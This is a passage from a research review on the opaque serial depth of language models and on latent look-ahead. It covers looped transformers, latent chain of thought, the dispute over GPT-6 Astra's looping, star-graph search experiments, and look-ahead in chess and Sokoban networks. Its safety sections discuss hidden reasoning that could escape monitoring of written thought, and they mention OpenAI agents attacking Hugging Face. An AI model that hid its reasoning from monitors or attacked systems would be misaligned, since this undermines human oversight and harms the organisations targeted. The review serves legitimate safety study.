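with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the width would add 4 to the 76 steps in each layer, and doubling the text would add 1, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. That explains their finding that depth closely follows layer count across open models.

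Developers have added layers slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token), so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Their projection combines this trend with fivefold yearly growth in training compute and the standard balance between model size and data. None of the open models they studied exceeds 17,000 steps. They would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that many, but they haven't measured any.

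Two open models have much more serial depth than their layer counts suggest. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, runs two long normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, adding 12,200 serial steps. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so hardly any reasoning can happen in it. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure a flaw in their measure.

The other is Kimi-K3, which has layers that pass an internal state from token to token, as a recurrent network does. Its depth is still only moderately higher than that of an ordinary transformer, because the updates to its state are simple enough to combine in parallel. The recurrent growth rate applies in full only when the updates can't be combined this way.

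### Running the layers again

A looped transformer that runs its whole stack of layers *k* times before each token has *k* times the serial depth of a single pass through the stack. A 32-layer model that loops twice has about the same serial depth as an ordinary 64-layer model but stores half as many layers.

Apart from the number of steps it allows, looping helps a planner because search repeats the same operation many times. An ordinary transformer has to learn a separate copy of that operation in every layer that uses it, while a looped transformer can learn it once and apply it repeatedly, each time to the previous result.

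*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on an alignment forum, lists the loop counts of published models. The list comes from an AI-written literature summary, so it is weaker evidence than the papers themselves. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. Later models use fewer. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest model on the list at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of small experiments, plain looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Using a small number of loops currently seems to be the better use of computing power, but the post's author knew of no direct test at the scale of frontier models.

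Serial depth also depends on what the loops can read. Normally each loop has its own store of keys and values, so, as in an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only what the same layer computed at earlier positions, and only from the same loop. The paper that introduced Huginn also proposes a version in which layers at different depths share one store. The first loop at a new word could then read what the last loop computed at the previous word. According to Sheffield and colleagues, this version's serial depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

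### Reasoning that skips the token

In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding its final internal state, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, straight back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. Meta's COCONUT is the best-known design. If nobody can read these states, a thousand reasoning steps have a thousand times the depth of one forward pass. For a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, that is about 2 million elementary steps instead of 1,954.

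Full-bandwidth transformers go further by passing an internal state from each position to the next while also producing ordinary tokens. The model may write normal text while running a second chain of computation that the text doesn't show. Over Gemma 3 1B's context of 32,768 tokens, the longest serial path could reach about 64 million steps.

Designs like these would remove the limit on serial depth while a model learns to predict finished documents, which is where the argument for a simulated planner needs it removed. The model can't write notes of its own during this training, but if it could pass its internal state from each word to the next, it could start working out a character's next move pages before the move appears and continue at each word in between.

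The extra depth slows training, because exact training on such a chain has to go word by word, as it did for older recurrent networks. The 64 million steps are only an upper bound, since a model could pass its state along for a whole book and use it only to remember names.

### Diffusion, and a factor of 26

Text diffusion models fill a stretch of text with random or blank tokens and then revise all the positions together over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Two such models, LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens from one step to the next, so under the rules of Sheffield and colleagues their opaque serial depth is that of a single step.

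DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's diffusion version of a Gemma 4 model, is harder to classify. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and also, for each position, a blend of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A blend can keep several alternatives open at once, and it isn't text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways:

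| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure comes from chaining 48 revision steps into one path. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so its normal depth is a quarter to a third of that figure.

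To decide which figure to use, Engels and colleagues cut each blend to its eight most probable tokens, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They also found that the most probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, although the lists of eight contained many tokens with no obvious meaning. These results are good evidence for the lower figure for this model as Google DeepMind trained it.

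Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless put DiffusionGemma among the high-depth designs, because pre-training on human text didn't give blends of embeddings a meaning. Their rules concern what the channel between steps could carry, whereas Engels and colleagues tested what the model now sends through it. Engels and colleagues also warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make the states of future models much harder to read.

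The Gemma 4 baseline also shows how rough these bounds are. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each token passes through only a few of its many specialized subnetworks. Its bound is well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues report for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not a mixture of experts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than others, based on a 28-layer test model with a bound of 4,096.

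### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was about to release. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the stricter depth measure, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

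*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) includes other critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

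Looping adds computation between tokens, but a looped transformer of this design still outputs a token after each forward pass and can write out its reasoning. Kahn also writes that the final answer is a looped model's only natural-language output, which is wrong for this design.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra has no hidden chain running through thousands of tokens, because that would multiply its depth by far more than two. It could still have a few loops, and the guess in the forum post is three or four.

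Outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of steps, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the ordinary growth rate of 22% a year, depth would take more than three years to double.

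Greenblatt replied that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops, set low for now. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because making it deeper means training new layers. Huginn, a looped model, does have one, but some other looped models behave unpredictably when run for more loops than they were trained with. OpenAI could test this directly on Astra.

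People also disagree about how much hidden depth is worrying. The forum post quotes the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who sets the threshold at 100,000 serial operations between readable words. He counts about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, so it would reach that threshold after 250 loops. His operations are much larger units than the gates that Sheffield and colleagues count. Their formula gives about 8,000 steps for GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

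Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted there, consulted experts on circuit complexity and reports that a depth limit provides real assurance only when it is very low. Path doubling supports this, since it makes a hundred layers deep enough for any map that fits into a prompt.

If looping took a model from 100 layers to the equivalent of 200, it could follow 100 more lookups in sequence. A wide game tree would still not fit, because each loop reuses the same streams and adds no room for more boards.

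According to TNW (2026), Pachocki said he would write more on the subject and that OpenAI would share more about the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues published a first version of their measure on 10 September. In the later version, they still describe the looping as suggested by press reports and say it is unclear why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, has proposed that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models and let outsiders verify it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret architecture could report its model's depth as a multiple of that of a public model such as Gemma 3, calculated in the same way.

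## Training transformers to find paths in graphs

A forward pass has enough layers for many path-finding problems, but a model benefits only if training produces weights that use them. Researchers test this with graphs, which are abstract maps of nodes (places) and edges (the roads between them). They can generate millions of graphs, set exactly how far ahead a model has to look, and require an answer without written working.

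### The star-graph task

In the star-graph task, several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of all the edges, the central node as the start, and the far end of one branch as the target. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. Here is a star with three branches of three steps each:

7 – 12 – 4 – 31

7 – 25 – 18 – 9

7 – 40 – 3 – 22

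The model gets the graph in this drawing as a list of edges, such as "18 9, 7 40, 4 31, 12 4, 3 22, 7 12, 25 18, 40 3, 7 25", followed by the start, 7, and the target, 9. The correct answer is 25, the next node on the path.

Picking one of 7's neighbours at random gives the right answer a third of the time. Looking only at the graph near 7 doesn't improve on that, because 12, 25 and 40 each have two edges and are equally far from the end of a branch, and the node numbers are random. An efficient method is to work backwards from 9. The pair containing 9 gives 18, and the other pair containing 18 gives 25, which is a neighbour of 7. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. A model could also follow all three branches forwards at once. Either way, it has to compute steps beyond the one it outputs, so accuracy above one third on new graphs is evidence of look-ahead. Researchers count this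 as a three-step problem because the path has three edges, although the second lookup finds the answer.

Less symmetrical graphs allow shortcuts. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes tests on graphs where the number of edges at a node hinted at the answer. Models without a latent-reasoning stage relied on this hint, so they may have searched less than their accuracy suggests.

### Shortcuts under teacher forcing

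Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, asked models for the whole path, which in the example is 7, 25, 18, 9. They trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a recurrent network. Each model learned from 200,000 graphs, all the same shape as the test graphs. The models fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they found the right path only about as often as if they had picked a branch at random.

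Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it learns to predict the next one. When the model has to predict 18, its input already contains 25, so it only needs to find the pair "25 18". They named this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, so once a model has learned it, the first node is the only one where looking ahead still improves its predictions.

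They checked this by giving the trained models a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The models followed that branch to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. The rate was lower only on graphs with many branches, which were hard to train on at all.

Writing the path in reverse solved the problem. In the order 9, 18, 25, 7, each node can be found from the previous one with a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the earlier answer tokens with blanks, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The models usually couldn't fit even the training graphs this way. It worked on some easier graphs, where the pretrained GPT-2 learned the later nodes of the path first, as we would expect if it was working backwards.

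*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that small transformers failed on star graphs when trained to predict only the next token, but succeeded by working backwards when trained to predict two tokens at a time.

Why is the first node so hard to learn? Suppose the search is a chain of *l* operations, and for each one training has to select the right operation out of *c* candidates. There are

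*c* × *c* × … × *c* = *c*^*l*

possible chains, and a single wrong operation makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten candidates, three steps give 1,000 chains and eight steps give 100 million. Log loss offers no guidance along the way. Guessing among three branches costs ln 3, or 1.10, and a network that has found 18 but cannot take the next step still pays 1.10. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that learning takes exponential time under assumptions like these. Real training can be luckier, since a network's weights may already contain some of the operations.

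### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by choosing the training graphs carefully. Their graphs had one-way edges and no loops, and paths could branch and rejoin. The model had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured the difficulty of a problem by its look-ahead:

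*L* = min(length of the correct path, length of the longest wrong path)

A wrong path here is one that leaves the start and never meets the correct path again. If every wrong path stops after two steps, a model only has to look two steps ahead, because any path that continues further must be the correct one.

They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, using graphs of up to 41 nodes. One model learned from graphs with randomly placed edges. Most of these problems had a look-ahead of one or two, and deeper ones were exponentially rarer. This model did poorly even at a look-ahead of five, although its training data included such problems. Another model learned from a balanced mixture that contained every look-ahead up to 20 equally often and had no useful shortcuts. It was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. A model whose balanced training stopped at a look-ahead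 of 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They found that the network stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap, so {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} become {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

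The network does this for all nodes at once, so training found a version of path doubling. Following one edge per layer could not cover 20 steps in six layers. Saparov and colleagues found that this algorithm accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the trained models, and the same analysis didn't find it in an untrained network. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, because the model had more layers than it needed. The researchers think this is why training on up to 12 steps didn't carry over to 20.

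The task was much harder to learn on larger graphs. For each graph size, 14 eight-layer models were trained on 236 million examples, each from different random starting weights. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models reached a plateau in the loss sooner, but they didn't reliably need less training to get past it.

Letting the models write down intermediate steps helped only partly. When they had to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, three layers were enough for every graph size tested. But the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn it, but more computation.

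Unlike in language models, each position in these networks could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Saparov and colleagues also tried the ordinary one-way design and saw the same difficulty with scale.

### Training on a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, also used star graphs, but their models output only the first node, so there was no earlier part of the answer to copy from. Each training run used graphs of a single depth, which removed the easy cases. If a model learned three-step graphs, the researchers started again from its original weights with four-step graphs, and so on.

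They tried stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. To compare them fairly, they converted accuracy into a skill score, where *k* is the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 0 matches guessing and 1 is perfect. A depth counted as discovered if a model scored clearly above 0 for at least one number of branches. Guessing had a one-in-100,000 chance of passing the statistical test.

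| Model | Training graphs per run | Most steps discovered | Branch numbers solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The Qwen models are open models from Alibaba, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model from OpenAI. Going from a tiny network to GPT-4o added only two steps. The comparison is imperfect because the larger models were trained on far fewer graphs to save money, and 100 examples is very few for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues argue that more data probably wouldn't remove the limit, since skill drops from nearly perfect to zero with one extra step, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

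Chance seems to play a part in the last column's results. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs with four or five branches but failed on the smaller ones with two or three. If capacity were the only limit, the model would be more likely to fail on the larger graphs.

The models first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which raised their accuracy to the level of guessing. The small transformer's accuracy on new graphs then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at that level while the network memorized its training graphs. The fine-tuned language models went through similar stages.

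Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they tested it by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It managed five steps without examples and seven when the prompt contained three solved graphs, and it failed at eight. At six steps, its average skill with examples was 0.63. These results are weaker evidence about discovery, because they mainly measure what OpenAI's training had already taught the model. But for the other models they tested, fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt, so they treat seven steps as a lower bound for what GPT-5.4 could learn.

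Models that learned from five-step graphs could also solve some longer ones. Qwen3-32B did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps. The study's abstract gives eight as the limit, although in its detailed results GPT-4o still did better than guessing at nine. But no model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned to do better than guessing.

On longer graphs, many wrong answers lay on the correct branch but too far from the start, such as 18 instead of 25 in the example. These made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model seems to have worked backwards from the target and run out of steps. The small transformer's attention also fits this explanation. When it solved graphs with four or five branches, its early layers attended to the target and its later layers to edges nearer the start.

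In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the nodes from the target back to the first step. All the language models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, though it failed on some with many branches. Writing out the path backward on a star graph is easier than the depth-first search that Saparov and colleagues tested, because the path back from the target never forks.

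### Executing a search and discovering it

A network can execute a search if some setting of its weights carries it out. Training discovers the search if gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the weights to lower the loss, reaches such a setting. The ceilings of three to five steps are limits on what training discovers.

A shortage of layers can't explain these failures. The small transformer failed at four steps with eight layers, and Xu and colleagues found that versions with 16 and 32 layers did too. Even at one edge per layer, 32 layers are more than enough for four steps, and path doubling would need only two rounds. Adding attention heads or widening the network didn't help either, and some of these changes made the model worse on three-step graphs.

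Other theoretical results also put the limit on what a transformer can execute far higher. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^*L* steps across, or nine steps for two layers and 6,561 for eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs transformers with *k* layers that look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers. But its proof that training succeeds covers only a two-layer model learning from curated data with the search written out.

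Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the training. They first taught the small transformer to write its backtracking steps, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to answer immediately. On graphs with two branches, it then solved six steps in a single pass. This showed that the design had enough layers, even though it had failed at four steps when trained on answers alone. With more branches, this method got no further than three steps, so a small network's capacity begins to matter as graphs get wider.

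Training on a mix of path lengths makes the search easier to discover because a longer search repeats the same operation. A network can lower its loss on two-step graphs by learning one lookup, then on three-step graphs by using the result in a second lookup, so each improvement helps on some of the examples. A network trained only on six-step graphs can't lower its loss until nearly the whole chain works. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a version of this for chains of *k* functions, in a standard model of learning that covers many methods similar to gradient descent. It shows that without easier cases, either the computation or the number of examples must grow exponentially with *k*.

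Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the star-graph test in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026). Models fine-tuned only on answers again got no further than two or three steps, while models trained with supervision on the intermediate steps went several times further. The figure of five therefore depends on the training method, and we shouldn't read it as a general limit on what a forward pass can do.

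Extra supervision can also hurt. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares two ways to train looped transformers to decide whether one node can be reached from another. Each loop could gather information from only one step further away. Models trained with their answers scored after every loop reached 65–70% accuracy on 12-step paths after a single loop, which required a shortcut. Models scored only on the final answer learned to solve ten-step paths, with 88–100% accuracy at the largest width. Scoring every loop trained the model to give the final answer before it had run enough loops to work it out, whereas the backtracking exercise taught the correct intermediate nodes. The looped design also made a step-by-step method easier to discover, because it reuses one set of weights and already restricted each loop to neighbouring nodes.

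How deep a learned search can go seems to depend on how deep it went in training. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) reports that a model taught a looped operation up to depth *d* could execute it reliably to about 1.5*d*, up to a ceiling. The increase from five to eight on star graphs is similar, but Xu and colleagues counted any result above guessing, a much lower standard than reliable execution.

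### Does ordinary text contain the easy cases?

Language models train on problems of varying depth, so the strictest version of the star-graph test, which uses a single fixed depth, is harsher than ordinary training. Text contains many questions that take one or two steps, such as who someone's grandmother is, and fewer that take five or six. This mixture may be closer to the random graphs of Saparov and colleagues, where deep problems were too rare to learn from, than to their balanced graphs.

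The amount of training data may also matter a great deal. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on facts about 500 invented people, then on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Two-step questions took about 20,000 training examples, three-step questions about 200,000, and four-step questions about two million. If the number kept growing tenfold with each step, seven-step questions would take two billion. The models needed this much data mostly because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the models learned four-step questions from 20,000 examples.

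Introducing the easier questions first substantially cut the data needed, but mixing them with the harder ones gave only modest gains. This matters because developers don't generally sort ordinary text by the number of reasoning steps. However, the models still learned from the balanced graphs, which weren't in order of difficulty either. The difference may be that every step on a graph is the same operation, whereas each relation between people requires its own set of stored facts. Planning in real text probably involves some of both, since looking one move further ahead in chess repeats an operation, but the steps in planning a business trip have little in common.

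Ye and colleagues proved that training their simplified transformer on graphs small enough for its layers to handle pushes it towards the correct algorithm, while training on larger graphs pushes it towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. When they limited the training data to graphs the model could handle, ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm. Training on human writing may likewise teach a model shortcuts, because some of that writing contains the results of long deliberation that no forward pass could reproduce.

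Ordinary text also reveals later parts of a plan, as the star paths did. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The writer has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training has both in its input when it predicts the resolution, so they conjecture that it can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction without learning how the writer planned it. They didn't test this on stories.

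Ordinary training still produces some latent search. Without examples or fine-tuning on the task, GPT-5.4 had an average skill of 0.96 on three-step stars, 0.86 on four-step stars and 0.46 on five-step stars. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, which may include artificial puzzles of this kind, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the ability came from human writing.

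## Look-ahead inside networks that play games

A network can find the first node on a star graph only by search or luck. It could play a board game well either by looking ahead or by judging positions without looking ahead, as strong human players often do. Games therefore let researchers study what networks learn when both methods would help.

Games also make answers easy to check. A chess move is good or bad because of the moves that follow it, and a powerful engine can usually identify the best one. Playing strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Like AlphaGo, the strongest chess programs pair a neural network with a separate search. Researchers can switch the search off and let the network play its first choice, so that any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

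### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose network learned to predict which moves a tree search would favour. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that uses the 64 squares as its tokens. Every square can attend to every other, and one forward pass gives a probability for each legal move.

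The researchers needed positions that are hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations should represent the rook's move to h4.

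Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of one run of a network into another:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that ruins the winning move but hardly affects the smaller network's output.
2. Run Leela on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original board, but at one square in one layer, substitute the saved activations.
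4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's target mattered most in the last layers, which suggests that information travels from h4 to g6 in between.

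An attention head in layer 12 seems to do much of the look-ahead. One of its attention weights moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. In puzzles longer than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from the third move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, so Leela seems to compute what the piece would do after reaching that square.

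Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's target square, the probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The conditions were favourable, since Leela had solved every puzzle in the set and the opponent's reply was easy to guess. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the rest.

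### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same methods to look for the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell for later moves. It was low for the seventh, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

The head in layer 12 also helped with the later moves. It responded most when two moves in a row landed on the same square and the next move landed on a different one, whether these were moves one to three or three to five. The network may be reusing one step of a search, but it could also have learned to recognize a common tactical pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence doesn't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

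Search also requires considering alternative lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability roughly evenly between two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the target square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela therefore represents both lines, and information about the later part of one affects the choice between them.

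That is close to a comparison, but it is hard to interpret because the probabilities of all legal moves sum to one, so weakening one line automatically strengthens the other. Leela might score each line by evaluating the position it leads to or by recognizing a familiar pattern in it, and the patching result is consistent with both.

Any search Leela runs must be narrow, because its streams hold only 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers at each layer. A full game tree four moves deep has 810,000 final positions, far too many to store there.

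### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found Leela's preferred move after each layer by feeding that layer's activations to the output stage without the later layers' contributions. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, a check, a quiet rook move and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

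They also had these unfinished versions of Leela play each other. If we count the first layer as layer 0, the ratings were 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. The ratings start to rise steeply at about the depth where information from the third move reaches the first move's square, which suggests that look-ahead causes the rise but doesn't prove it.

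Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 difficult puzzles that Leela solved at a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. When they repeated the earlier patching and probing on these puzzles, they found similar signs of look-ahead. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela's final choice was a quiet move.

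The last layers may favour safe play. To test this, the activations at layer 13 were shifted in a direction that reduces the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had abandoned. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift must do more than recover solutions a layer had already found.

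Leela's training objective doesn't explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues took the abandoned puzzles and ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on them. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it's wrong.

Look-ahead is only one of several influences on Leela's move. Leela sometimes represents a forced checkmate but plays something else, whereas a program that chose by search alone would play any checkmate it found.

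### A network trained on an engine's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a legal move, which would take a single machine about 8,864 days. The largest transformer, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, learned to predict the winning chances Stockfish assigned to each move.

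To play, a program runs the transformer once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. The program compares these moves outside the network but doesn't look further ahead.

| Player | Outside search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
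| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of players, but strong players who reviewed the games found another likely reason. In most of the losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the transformer took a pawn on h3 with its bishop, and a pawn advance to g4 won the bishop. A search a few moves deep would have caught the mistake.

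The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It rated all the surest wins at close to 100%, so it might start on a five-move checkmate when a three-move one was available. It had no memory of earlier turns and could switch plans on the next move.

Ruoss and colleagues read their network as amortized planning: Stockfish's searches took place before training, and the network learned a shortcut to their results. Two of their experiments support this reading:

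- A version with 9 million parameters dropped from 2054 to 1539 on Lichess when the pieces started in shuffled positions. A search procedure works from any starting position, although learned evaluations would still get worse.
- With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If each layer added a step of search, we might expect more layers to keep helping. But the deeper networks were also narrower, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

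Neither experiment rules out look-ahead inside the network, because Ruoss and colleagues measured its play but not its activations. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may look ahead too. Leela's network also learned from search results. A network can amortize search in this way and still compute a few moves ahead as part of the shortcut it learned.

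### Sokoban agents that keep a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a recurrent network for such tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. In the version that later studies examined most closely, three layers run three times before each action. The network then carries its internal state over to the next step.

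In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in this state. They trained probes to predict where the agent and boxes would go, watched the plans form, and showed that editing the plans changed the agent's behaviour. They say the method the network learned strongly resembles a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, with many parts running in parallel.

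*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder levels. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

They also measured the effect of extra thinking steps, in which the network receives the same picture again and the game ignores its chosen action. Six of these at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, its attempts without them tended to push the first box into place about four steps too early. More than 16 thinking steps slightly reduced the benefit.

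Trained agents also walk in circles at the start of some levels without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. The plan represented in the network improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers made the agents take six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agents thus seem to have learned to walk in circles as a way to get more computation before a push that can't be undone.

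Recurrence lets the network build a plan over many actions, so the plan can reach 50 steps ahead. The network runs nine layer steps before each action, so a 30-move solution allows 270, and six thinking steps add 54 more. Leela, by contrast, must choose each move in a single pass through 15 layers. An ordinary language model also gets only one pass per token, even if it is looped.

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15 squares on a side, but failed on anything larger no matter how many thinking steps it had.

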